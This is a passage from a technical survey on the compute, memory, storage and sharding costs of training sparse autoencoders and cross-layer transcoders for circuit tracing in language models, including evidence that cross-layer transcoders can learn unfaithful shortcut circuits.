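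If the starting point was 16 bits, zstd must have contributed a factor of 1.8. This is plausible if a few very large values determine the scale, because most of the other values then round to a few small integers, which compress well. It would also explain the large error. How much the error matters depends on how it was measured. A 12.5% error in a vector's length is only 1.6% when squared, but 12.5% of the variance would be nearly half the 27% that Zhuo and colleagues' CLT leaves unexplained.

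*CLT-Forge* reports a reduction in storage from approximately 20 TB to around 4 TB for a run of 300 million tokens on Llama 3.2 1B. These figures are hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives 39 TB for MLP inputs and outputs at 16 bits. One vector per layer would take 19.7 TB, so the 20 TB may count only the inputs or only the outputs, although a CLT needs both. The 4 TB is also lower than expected, since 20 divided by 3.6 is 5.6. Anyone planning a similar run should probably allow for 11 TB, which is 39 divided by 3.6.

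Reusing a smaller store of activations saves more space than compression does. Koriagin and colleagues found that 20 million distinct activations were sufficient for 16,000 latents. At 16 bits, these take up 164 GB, compared with 10.5 TB for the full 1.28 billion. For 128,000 latents, the store grows to 1.3 TB, which still fits on a single disk.

When a team reuses activations in training, the number of distinct activations it needs depends on the text and on how much quality it will give up. In runs of 640 million tokens with 32,000 latents, Koriagin and colleagues needed 40 million distinct activations for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text to come within half a percentage point of the variance explained without reuse. To come within a quarter of a point, they needed 80 million for Python.

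These tests mostly measure how well the SAE works as a whole. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with others trained on 500 million, and warns that SAEs that behave similarly may not have learned the same features. A small store is therefore safer for tuning settings than for training a dictionary whose individual latents other people will study.

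### Why teams shuffle tokens

Activations from the same text resemble one another, because the tokens share a topic, a language and often a style. A batch made of a few whole texts therefore contains less information than a batch of the same size drawn from many texts. To mix texts within a batch, a team has to shuffle the activations, which are far larger than the tokens. Shuffling the tokens before running the subject model would change the activations, since each one depends on the text before it.

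A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If a batch of $N$ tokens comes from texts of $m$ tokens each, and tokens within a text have an average correlation of $\rho$ in what they contribute to training, the batch is worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.01, which is only an illustration, and that texts have 1,024 tokens. An unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens is then worth about 365, and one of 131,072 is worth about 11,700. The larger batch still has plenty of variety, but the team pays to process all 131,072 tokens.

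Shuffling is also useful for some dictionary designs, such as BatchTopK, for a further reason. BatchTopK selects the most active latents across a whole batch instead of for each token, and Zhuo and colleagues note that it relies on large, randomly mixed batches.

Researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle individual tokens and found that training without shuffling led to significantly worse performance. Lindsey and colleagues found that omitting shuffling made training less stable but had minimal impact on the final result. Both groups report this only briefly, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

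Batch size is the most obvious candidate explanation, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling may matter less when batches are large. Tuning is another. In 2024 comments on *A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's SAE paper, was confident that unshuffled training eventually reaches the same result with a well-tuned learning rate and batch size, but guessed that it takes substantially more tokens. If so, dropping shuffling will produce a worse dictionary when the other settings and token budget stay the same, but may make little difference with suitable settings and long enough training.

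Another commenter doubted that the loss would be large with OpenAI's batches, which held 131,072 tokens from texts of 64 tokens each. By the formula above, with the same guess for $\rho$, such a batch would lose only about 40% of its value. Gao still thought a substantial loss was 80% likely. The commenter then conceded that larger models may share more information between the tokens of a text, which would make shuffling more important for them. This would fit the two reports, since Anthropic trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the open replications used smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

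Leaving out the shuffle can save memory and simplify the code. The CLT library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, generates activations as needed without a buffer, so it can calculate the gradients for one layer before the next layer's activations exist.

### Shuffling more data than fits in memory

Most groups compromise with a rolling buffer of activations. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B this way. The buffer starts full and shuffled. Training draws batches from it until half is gone, then the subject model refills it and the buffer is shuffled again.

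A buffer of a million tokens holds about 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 4,096 contains about four tokens from each text instead of four whole texts. By the same formula, this removes nearly all the loss within a batch. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their stored activations in groups of about a million and speculated that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though they didn't test this systematically. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that partial shuffles could work as well as full ones.

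For circuit tracing, even a buffer is large, because it has to hold activations from every layer. The activations for a million tokens take up 131 GB for Llama 3.2 1B, more than the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100, and about 1.3 TB for Gemma 3 27B.

Fully shuffling a cache on disk is harder. The simplest method reads the whole cache to fill memory with a random selection of activations, writes them out as one shuffled chunk, and repeats this for each remaining chunk. With 1 TB of memory, shuffling 131 TB this way means reading the cache 131 times, or about 17 PB of reads.

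A program can fully shuffle the cache in two passes. In the first, it reads the cache and appends each activation to a randomly chosen file out of, say, 200. In the second, it loads one file at a time into memory, shuffles it and writes it back. Each pass reads and writes all the data once, so the program moves about 520 TB altogether. If the cache is much larger, the files may not fit in memory, and the program then has to split them again in a third pass.

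Anthropic seems to have moved from the first method to the second, though the available accounts are second-hand. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of an Anthropic engineering post, describes this change for a 100 TB shuffle. Strad, a blogger who summarised a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, writes that shuffling increasingly slowed their experiments as the data approached petabytes, until redesigning the shuffle was worth the time.

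## Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

A CLT has several times as many parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of latents, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The factor is about 7 for Gemma 2 2B and grows with the depth of the subject model. Anthropic's researchers think the extra parameters are worthwhile because CLTs give shorter and more complete graphs. Work from 2026 suggests that some of those graphs are short because the CLT skips steps in the subject model's computation.

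### Counting the parameters

Suppose the subject model has $L$ layers and the CLT has $n$ latents in each. A latent in the first layer writes to all $L$ layers and a latent in the last layer writes to one, so the average latent has $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors. It also has one encoder vector. Each vector has $d$ numbers, which gives

$$P_{\text{CLT}} = nLd\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right) = \frac{ndL(L+3)}{2}$$

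At a fixed width per layer, a subject model twice as deep needs a CLT with nearly four times as many parameters. PLTs of the same width have $2ndL$ parameters between them, so the CLT is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{L+3}{4}$$

This comes to 7.25 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 11.25 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

The compute follows from the parameter count. Decoder parameters take the usual 6 FLOPs per token. Encoder parameters take only 4, because the activations are fixed data and training never needs to calculate how to change them. With $N = nL$ latents in total and $T$ training tokens,

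$$C_{\text{CLT}} \approx NdT(3L + 7)$$

Ameisen and colleagues published cost estimates for two CLTs on Gemma 2 models to guide other groups. The table compares these estimates with the formula.

| | CLT for Gemma 2 2B | CLT for Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Activation size | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Latents in all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
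| Parameters, calculated | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| FLOPs, calculated | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| FLOPs, published | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| H100-hours at 50% utilisation, calculated | 220 | 4,010 |
| H100-hours at 50% utilisation, published | 210 | 3,844 |

The calculated figures are 3% to 5% too high. Using Ameisen and colleagues' rounded figure of $L/2$ decoder vectors per latent, instead of $(L+1)/2$, removes most of the gap. Running Gemma to produce the activations would add about 1% to either total.

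The assumption of 50% utilisation is much harder to meet. The Llama 3.2 1B run in *CLT-Forge* used 300 million tokens and took roughly 140 H100-hours. The formula gives $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for this run, which would take 20 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. Actual utilisation was therefore about 7%, or lower if the library skipped inactive latents for part of the training. At 7%, the smaller Gemma CLT would take about 1,500 H100-hours instead of 210. A group without Anthropic's engineers should probably plan for a figure closer to 1,500.

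### Fitting a CLT in memory

Most groups train dictionaries with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At 32 bits per number, the parameter takes 4 bytes and the two averages together take 8. The next table gives the memory, calculated from the parameter formula, for four CLTs at three levels of precision. It leaves out the gradients, which add 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits.

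| CLT | Parameters | 32-bit weights and averages | 16-bit weights, 32-bit averages | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 1 million latents | 20 billion | 245 GB | 204 GB | 82 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2 million latents | 67 billion | 802 GB | 668 GB | 267 GB |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1.2 million latents | 94 billion | 1.1 TB | 942 GB | 377 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B, 5 million latents | 403 billion | 4.8 TB | 4.0 TB | 1.6 TB |

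Halving the precision of the weights saves only a sixth of the memory, because the optimizer's running averages take up most of it. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit weights work well. The averages generally had to stay at 32 bits, with stochastic rounding (rounding up or down at random, so that small updates are not always lost), or training became unstable. In some cases 8-bit averages worked.

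Dropping momentum, the average of recent gradients, halves the optimiser's memory. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with this but were still evaluating it in 2025. Google DeepMind set momentum to zero when training all of *Gemma Scope 2*, which suggests that dictionaries can be trained without it.

These savings can determine whether a CLT fits on one machine. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so the smaller Gemma CLT is slightly too large to fit with 32-bit averages. With 8-bit averages it fits easily, leaving room for the gradients and the batch. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the activations of 2 million latents take up 16 GB at 16 bits. The larger Gemma CLT needs at least 51 H100s with 32-bit averages or 21 with 8-bit averages, no matter how long training is allowed to take.

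PLTs don't have this problem, because a team can train one layer's PLT, save it and move on to the next. At 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, each PLT needs 2.7 GB for its weights and averages, at 16 and 32 bits respectively. The CLT needs 204 GB all at once, because every layer's output depends on latents from all the earlier layers. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{L(L+3)}{4}$$

or 76 for Llama's 16 layers. For Gemma 2 9B it would be over 470. A group with one chip and plenty of time can therefore train a full set of PLTs, but it can't trade time for memory in the same way with a CLT.

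The difference matters less to a group with many chips. Ameisen and colleagues put a fixed number of parameters on each chip, so a larger dictionary uses more chips, and each chip does the same amount of arithmetic per batch as it would for a PLT. However, the chips have to exchange far more data.

Memory requirements probably explain why Google DeepMind released CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Each CLT has 256,000 or 512,000 latents. If those figures are totals across layers, the larger CLT for the 1B model has about 8.8 billion parameters. A CLT with the same number of latents per layer for the 62-layer 27B model would have about 218 billion parameters, or 25 times as many. Google DeepMind also trained CLTs at two widths and two levels of sparsity, with and without an extra linear connection, so covering the 27B model in the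 same way would have required training at least eight CLTs.

Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders for every Gemma 3 model. A crosscoder is a dictionary that handles activations from several layers together, in this case four layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads one of the four layers and helps to rebuild the activations at that layer and the later ones among the four, so it has 2.5 decoder vectors on average. With 512,000 latents, a crosscoder for the 27B model has about 10 billion parameters.

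The crosscoders can show a concept persisting or changing from one part of the model to another. But they reconstruct activations instead of predicting the MLP blocks' outputs, and they omit most of the layers, so they can't replace a cross-layer transcoder in an attribution graph. Anyone tracing circuits in the larger Gemma 3 models with this release has to use its per-layer transcoders.

Google DeepMind used sparse kernels to make the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to depth instead of depth squared. The number of parameters still grows with depth squared, and the chips have to store every decoder vector, even those they rarely use. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained has more than 11 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B-Base, the model it was meant to explain.

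### Comparing CLTs and PLTs at equal cost

A fair comparison gives PLTs the same training compute as CLTs, which allows PLTs many more latents. Ameisen and colleagues report that at equal training compute, CLTs outperformed PLTs on some measures and roughly matched them on others, even without sparse kernels. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer latents in total to reach the same performance, which makes up for the extra compute each latent requires.

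The scaling laws make this plausible. If PLTs follow the power law that Zhuo and colleagues measured for CLTs, in which FVU scales as width to the power −0.16, making them 7.25 times as wide cuts their FVU by only 27%. A CLT for Gemma 2 2B would therefore break even on reconstruction if its FVU were 27% lower than that of PLTs with the same number of latents. The required reduction grows slowly with depth, to 32% for the deeper Gemma 2 9B.

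The most striking differences that Ameisen and colleagues show are not at equal cost. They gave the CLT and the PLTs for their 18-layer research model 10 million latents each. Only 17 of the layers have an MLP block, so by the formula the CLT had five times as many parameters. When they used it in place of all the MLP blocks, the model still chose the same next token on half of the test prompts, which was better than with the PLTs. (They had left out the prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

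The CLT also produced a graph with shorter paths on an analogy about capital cities, averaging 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output, compared with 3.7 for the PLTs. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. The completeness score, which measures the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, was almost the same, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs.

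The shorter paths can account for nearly all of the difference in replacement score. If a share $c$ of the influence at each step avoids the error nodes, then about $c^p$ of it survives a path of $p$ steps:

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, but the match is only suggestive because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. If the match is real, the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do and scores higher because it has fewer steps.

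*The Circuits Research Landscape* compares per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) at roughly matched cost. Lindsey and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens, using $2^{17}$ latents per layer for the PLTs and $2^{15}$ for the CLTs. Because GPT-2 has 12 layers, a CLT latent has on average 3.75 times as many parameters as a PLT latent, so the PLTs had about 7% more parameters in total. On 260 prompts, the CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, though the researchers describe the PLTs as not dramatically worse.

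That is a fairly modest gain for a dictionary that needs so much more memory at once, and the measure may favour CLTs for the reason just given. Matching parameter counts also does not account for a small group being able to train PLTs one at a time.

Google DeepMind also found that on Gemma 3 1B, CLT graphs needed fewer latents than per-layer graphs to account for a given share of the influence on the output. In a small image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy whether CLTs or PLTs replace the MLP blocks. Both work well in the late layers but poorly when they replace every layer at once. The clearest benefit of a CLT is therefore a shorter graph, and how useful that is depends on whether the omitted steps were redundant.

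### When a CLT skips a step

Latents in per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are sometimes redundant. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs of Ameisen and colleagues produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of "Copenhagen" latents, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, and a single missing latent no longer breaks the chain.

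In the same example, though, some "Copenhagen" latents activated a "Denmark" latent, and the two concepts then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. If Anthropic's model does work this way, the CLT reproduces the model's correct answer but misrepresents how the model computes it, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge as a risk of the design.

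*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives a case where the true mechanism is known. The researchers built a tiny network by hand to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
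$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The output $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore takes two steps, and it can't give the answer without the second neuron.

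The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it did so using only eight first-layer latents, and none of its second-layer latents ever activated. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer, so the CLT had learned a lookup table. A graph based on it would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, bypassing the intermediate results. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer latents did read the intermediate results.

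The training objective encourages this. With TopK, an active latent uses up one place in the budget regardless of how many layers it writes to, so the extra decoder vectors are free. Anthropic's penalty on a latent depends on its activity and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes vectors of length $r$ to $m$ layers, the combined length is

$$r\sqrt{m}$$

Using $m$ separate latents, one for each layer, gives a total penalty of $rm$. For nine layers, the penalty is $3r$ for a single latent and $9r$ for separate ones. The actual penalty flattens out at large values, which changes these numbers, but the single latent still has the lower penalty. Training therefore favours an early latent that predicts what later layers will write, whether those layers are repeating a computation or doing a new one.

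A lookup table can easily imitate a network with only 16 possible inputs. If the network had to check $m$ pairs instead of two, its first layer would need $2m$ neurons, while the table would need a latent for each of the $2^m$ inputs whose answer is yes. At ten pairs, that is 20 neurons against 1,024 latents. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, so many shortcuts of this kind should require too many latents to learn. They would still be worth learning for passages that recur often, where one latent can cover the whole case.

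The evidence from language models is preliminary. The researchers trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with the same settings, at about 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from latents in the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

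They also looked at how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The PLT graph combined latents for words about selling with latents for present-tense verbs in a list. The verb latents seem to be general. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these latents, so a reader would have concluded that Gemma was only reciting the text.

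The choice of dictionary can therefore change the explanation, but this result doesn't show that CLTs skip steps in general. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different groups, so they may have differed in more than architecture. This CLT may also just have failed to learn a latent for such verbs. The steering results suggest that Gemma uses something like the verb latents.

The pile-up in the first layer doesn't seem to be universal. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base had the most active latents in the middle layers, with a peak of about 14 in layer 16. In the report by Lindsey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's researchers write that the number of active latents generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Still, layer 3 of the Qwen CLT had nearly as many active latents as layer 16, although its output was much easier to reconstruct,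 and the last layer had fewer than one. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to early latents writing to later layers with little extra penalty. Counts like these can't show how much a CLT skips steps, because a latent in a middle layer can also skip the steps after it.

PLTs can also be unfaithful. Before the ICML paper appeared, Anthropic's Chris Olah demonstrated this in a single layer in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). He trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent that recognised that data point and wrote out the answer, although the layer itself gives it no special treatment. Repeating the data point more often or strengthening the sparsity penalty made such latents more likely.

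Olah argues that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the subject model, because it has to match the model after each step. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, which also has to match every layer's output but can predict the twentieth layer's output from what it read at the first layer.

As a possible remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP block's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Comparing two full Jacobians would be very expensive, but comparing their effects on random vectors $v$ is cheap:

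$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v\|^2$$

Adding this term to the loss removed the unwanted latent in the toy problem. Olah presents the result as very preliminary and expects an exact match to be undesirable in a real model, because superposition blurs the Jacobian.

There is also good evidence that CLT graphs are often roughly right about the mechanism. The graph for the Dallas prompt kept "Texas" as an intermediate step, and interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku confirmed it. More broadly, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in their graphs with the effect of suppressing the first latent in the subject model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed a latent in both the subject model and the CLT's imitation of it, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where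 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. CLT graphs therefore seem more reliable for a latent's effects on nearby layers than for its effects half the model away.

Researchers can find suspicious jumps with relatively little extra compute by using a second dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, training PLTs with the same total number of latents as the CLT adds only about an eighth to the CLT's training compute, and open PLTs already exist. If the PLT graph has an intermediate step that the CLT graph lacks, researchers can block that step's information from passing between the two layers of the subject model. If the model then fails, it was using the step.

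## Computing only the active latents across many chips

On any one token, the CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base activates 360 of its 1.2 million latents. Ordinary (dense) matrix multiplication still processes all 1.2 million, so nearly all of the decoder's arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Zhuo and colleagues used a sparse kernel, which skips these zeros. This cut the arithmetic by about 98%, but training ran only 2.9 times as fast. Estimates based on FLOPs leave out most of what the chips did in the remaining time.

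### Which calculations can skip latents

An inactive latent has an activity of zero, so its decoder vector adds nothing to the reconstruction. A small change to that vector would not affect the reconstruction either, so its gradient is zero. The latent's encoder vector gets no gradient for much the same reason: a small change to it would normally leave the latent inactive. For an SAE or PLT with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the costs per token are:

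| Calculation | Dense FLOPs | Sparse FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass: every latent's activity | $2nd$ | $2nd$ |
| Decoder forward pass: the reconstruction | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the decoder vectors | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the latents' activities | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |
| Gradient for the encoder vectors | $2nd$ | $2kd$ |

The encoder's forward pass has to compute every latent's activity, because the results determine which latents are active. At the token "Dallas", a latent for Paris should be inactive, but this isn't known until the chip has calculated its activity.

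Other systems avoid this kind of exhaustive search. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a lookup table with about a million entries. Each entry's key is made of two halves, so a search compares the query with only about 2,000 half-keys. An ordinary dictionary's encoder vectors are not built from shared halves like this.

Gao and colleagues, who wrote sparse kernels for OpenAI's SAEs, calculated a theoretical reduction in compute of up to sixfold. They also count a sixth product, for a bias subtracted from the input. In practice, the encoder's forward pass used much of the remaining compute, and its output took up much of the memory.

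A CLT can save far more, because its decoder does most of the arithmetic. Dense training takes $ndL(3L+7)$ FLOPs per token, with $n$ now the width per layer. If the encoder's forward pass is all that remains, the cost drops to about $2ndL$, which is smaller by a factor of

$$\frac{3L+7}{2}$$

This is about 27 for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 57 for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

Some training methods send gradients to inactive latents. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent using an approximate gradient, which can be nonzero for latents just below the threshold. Many groups also add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which requires a second decoder pass. Sparse kernels can handle this pass too if it uses only a few dead latents per token.

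### Why memory speed becomes the limit

A chip has to read a decoder vector from memory to use it. At 16 bits per number, a sparse kernel does 2 FLOPs for every 2 bytes it reads, or about 1 FLOP per byte. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a routine on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data if it does fewer than 156 FLOPs per byte. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 296 for the H100.

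Dense multiplication reads a decoder vector once and uses it for many tokens. A sparse kernel can reuse little of what it reads, because each token uses its own small selection of vectors.

Lindsey and colleagues report EleutherAI's timings of several kernels on about a million tokens. The dictionary had 524,288 latents, of which 128 were active per token, and each decoder vector had 2,048 numbers.

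| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, COO format | 8.35 s | not reported |
| PyTorch, embedding_bag | 1.87 s | not reported |
| PyTorch, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI's kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's kernel | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

COO and CSR are two formats for listing the active latents. COO stores a token number with every entry, while CSR groups the entries by token. The choice of format alone changes the forward time almost tenfold. Lindsey and colleagues recommend CSR for most uses because it easily handles a varying number of active latents.

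The two fastest kernels ran at about 95% of the speed that memory allows, so better code could hardly make them faster. At 16 bits per number, the forward pass reads about 550 GB of decoder vectors. An H100 can read that much in about 0.16 seconds, while the dense product would take about 2.3 seconds at peak speed. The sparse version is therefore only about 14 times faster, although it does 1/4,096 of the arithmetic.

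The backward pass is harder to speed up because many tokens in a batch may use the same latent. The chip has to add all their gradients to one vector without parallel threads overwriting each other's results. OpenAI's kernel uses atomic operations, which make conflicting additions happen one at a time. Meta's kernel sorts the entries first, so that all the contributions to a vector are together.

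Berges and colleagues found that PyTorch's embedding_bag used less than 0.4 TB per second of an H100's 3.35 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Their kernel reached 3 TB per second in the forward pass, and the whole operation, including the backward pass, ran six times faster. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy* (2025) reports that changing OpenAI's kernel to calculate the reconstruction error inside the decoder routine made training steps faster with the same peak memory.

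Dense multiplication is still faster when many latents are active. In the ideal case, the two methods take equal time when

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{\text{bytes read per second}}{\text{FLOPs per second}}$$

which is about 1 in 296 on an H100. *CLT-Forge* reports measured crossover points for a CLT with an activation size of 2,048:

| Latents per layer | Measured crossover | Ideal crossover on an H100 |
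|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | about 20 active | 55 active |
| 32,768 | about 50 active | 111 active |
| 65,536 | about 100 active | 221 active |

The measured crossovers are about half the ideal or less. The library uses PyTorch's embedding_bag, so a faster kernel would probably raise them.

L0 is usually high at the start of training and falls as the sparsity penalty takes effect, so the library monitors L0 and switches from dense to sparse decoding when L0 reaches the crossover point. In the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 65,536 latents per layer, L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

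### Two ways to split the dictionary

A large CLT has to be sharded, or split across chips, usually by latent. Each chip holds the encoder and decoder vectors for its own latents and computes their contribution to the reconstruction. The chips then perform an all-reduce, which sums these contributions and gives every chip the total.

The all-reduce is large because every partial result is as long as the full reconstruction, however few latents are active. For the Qwen CLT, each partial result has $36 \times 4{,}096 = 147{,}456$ numbers per token, which comes to 2.4 GB for a batch of 8,192 tokens at 16 bits per number.

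The alternative still splits the encoder by latent but splits the decoder by output dimension. With 128 chips, each chip holds 32 of the 4,096 numbers in every decoder vector. It can compute its slice of the reconstruction, and the error on that slice, without adding up results from other chips. However, it needs a list of the active latents from the whole dictionary. The chips build this list through an all-gather, in which each chip sends its own piece and receives the full set.

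For each active latent, the chips exchange its activity and three indices, which identify the token, layer and latent. With 360 active latents per token, that is 1,440 numbers per token, about 1% of the length of the reconstruction. Without sparsity, the chips would exchange the activities of all 1.2 million latents, eight times the length of the reconstruction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore recommend splitting everything across the chips by latent if the code does not make the activations sparse.

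TopK requires another exchange, because no single chip has the scores of all the latents and so can't identify the most active ones overall. In the method Zhuo and colleagues use, each chip sends its 360 highest scores. With 128 chips, that makes 46,080 scores per token, 32 times as many numbers as the active latents themselves require. Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by limiting each chip to twice an equal share of the active latents.

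In the report by Lindsey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's researchers describe a simpler rule in which each chip keeps the same number of latents, so no global comparison is needed. The drawback is that latents on different chips no longer compete with each other to be kept. The researchers were unsure whether this would harm their CLTs enough to outweigh the gain in speed.

Teams can also give several groups of chips a full copy of the dictionary and have each group process different tokens. The groups then have to combine their gradients for every parameter, which amount to 188 GB at 16 bits for a CLT with 94 billion parameters. Google DeepMind avoided this transfer in *Gemma Scope 2* by spreading each dictionary over many chips and making little use of copies. Gao and colleagues split their SAE with 16 million latents 512 ways and found that large batches were very important for keeping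 the overhead down. An SAE also has few layers, so the chips have little other work to do while they wait for data from each other.

EleutherAI compared two ways of dividing the decoder across four A40 chips in one machine, with 524,288 latents and 64 active per token. Dividing it by output dimension gave 47.8% utilisation, and dividing it by latent gave 40%. These percentages count only the arithmetic that a sparse implementation needs.

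Selecting the active latents also takes time. When EleutherAI replaced TopK with Groupmax, a faster selection rule, utilisation rose from 47.8% to 65.3%. This implies that TopK took about a quarter of the original running time. A faster TopK routine raised utilisation from 47.8% to 53.8%.

### A test on 128 GPUs

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues timed training steps of 8,192 tokens each for their Qwen3-8B-Base CLT on 128 GPUs.

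| Decoder split by | Decoding method | Computing and memory access | Communication | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Dense | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s |
| Output dimension | Dense | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s |
| Output dimension | Gather | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 0.436 s |
| Output dimension | embedding_bag | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s |

Changing the sharding nearly halved the step time without removing any arithmetic. When the decoder is divided by latent, each chip keeps a running total of the full reconstruction, which it reads and rewrites as it adds the contribution from each layer's latents. Dividing the decoder by output dimension makes each chip's running total 128 times smaller. Total decoder memory traffic falls by a factor of 2.2, by Zhuo and colleagues' count.

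Sparse decoding removes nearly all of the decoder's arithmetic, but the step time falls only from 0.552 to 0.355 seconds. The gather method copies the active decoder vectors into a temporary buffer before adding them up, while embedding_bag looks them up and adds them in one routine. Both methods benefit from a TopK rule that fixes the number of active latents per token, so the chips exchange lists of a known size.

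The full training run used 3.2 billion tokens, or about 390,000 batches. Multiplying the step times by the number of batches and GPUs gives about 14,200 GPU-hours (4.6 days) for the slowest method and 4,900 GPU-hours (1.6 days) for the fastest. The estimate for the fastest method is somewhat low, because training began with 3,600 active latents per token and took about a quarter of the run to come down to 360.

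### Why FLOPs give the wrong budget

The next table compares these totals, and the *CLT-Forge* run on Llama 3.2 1B, with the dense formula at 50% utilisation.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Dense formula at 50% utilisation | 20 H100-hours | 1,000 H100-hours |
| From measured times, dense | about 140 H100-hours | 14,200 GPU-hours |
| From measured times, sparse | not reported separately | 4,900 GPU-hours |
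| Measured time relative to the formula | 7 times | 14 times dense, 5 times sparse |

(The *CLT-Forge* figure is 136 H100-hours if one uses the rounded running time of 17 hours.)

The step times explain much of the factor of 14 for Qwen. The auxiliary loss runs the decoder twice, which nearly doubles the arithmetic. Communication takes 22% of each step, which contributes a factor of about 1.3. The remaining factor of 5.7 comes from slow computation, because each GPU ran at about 87 trillion FLOPs per second when it wasn't communicating.

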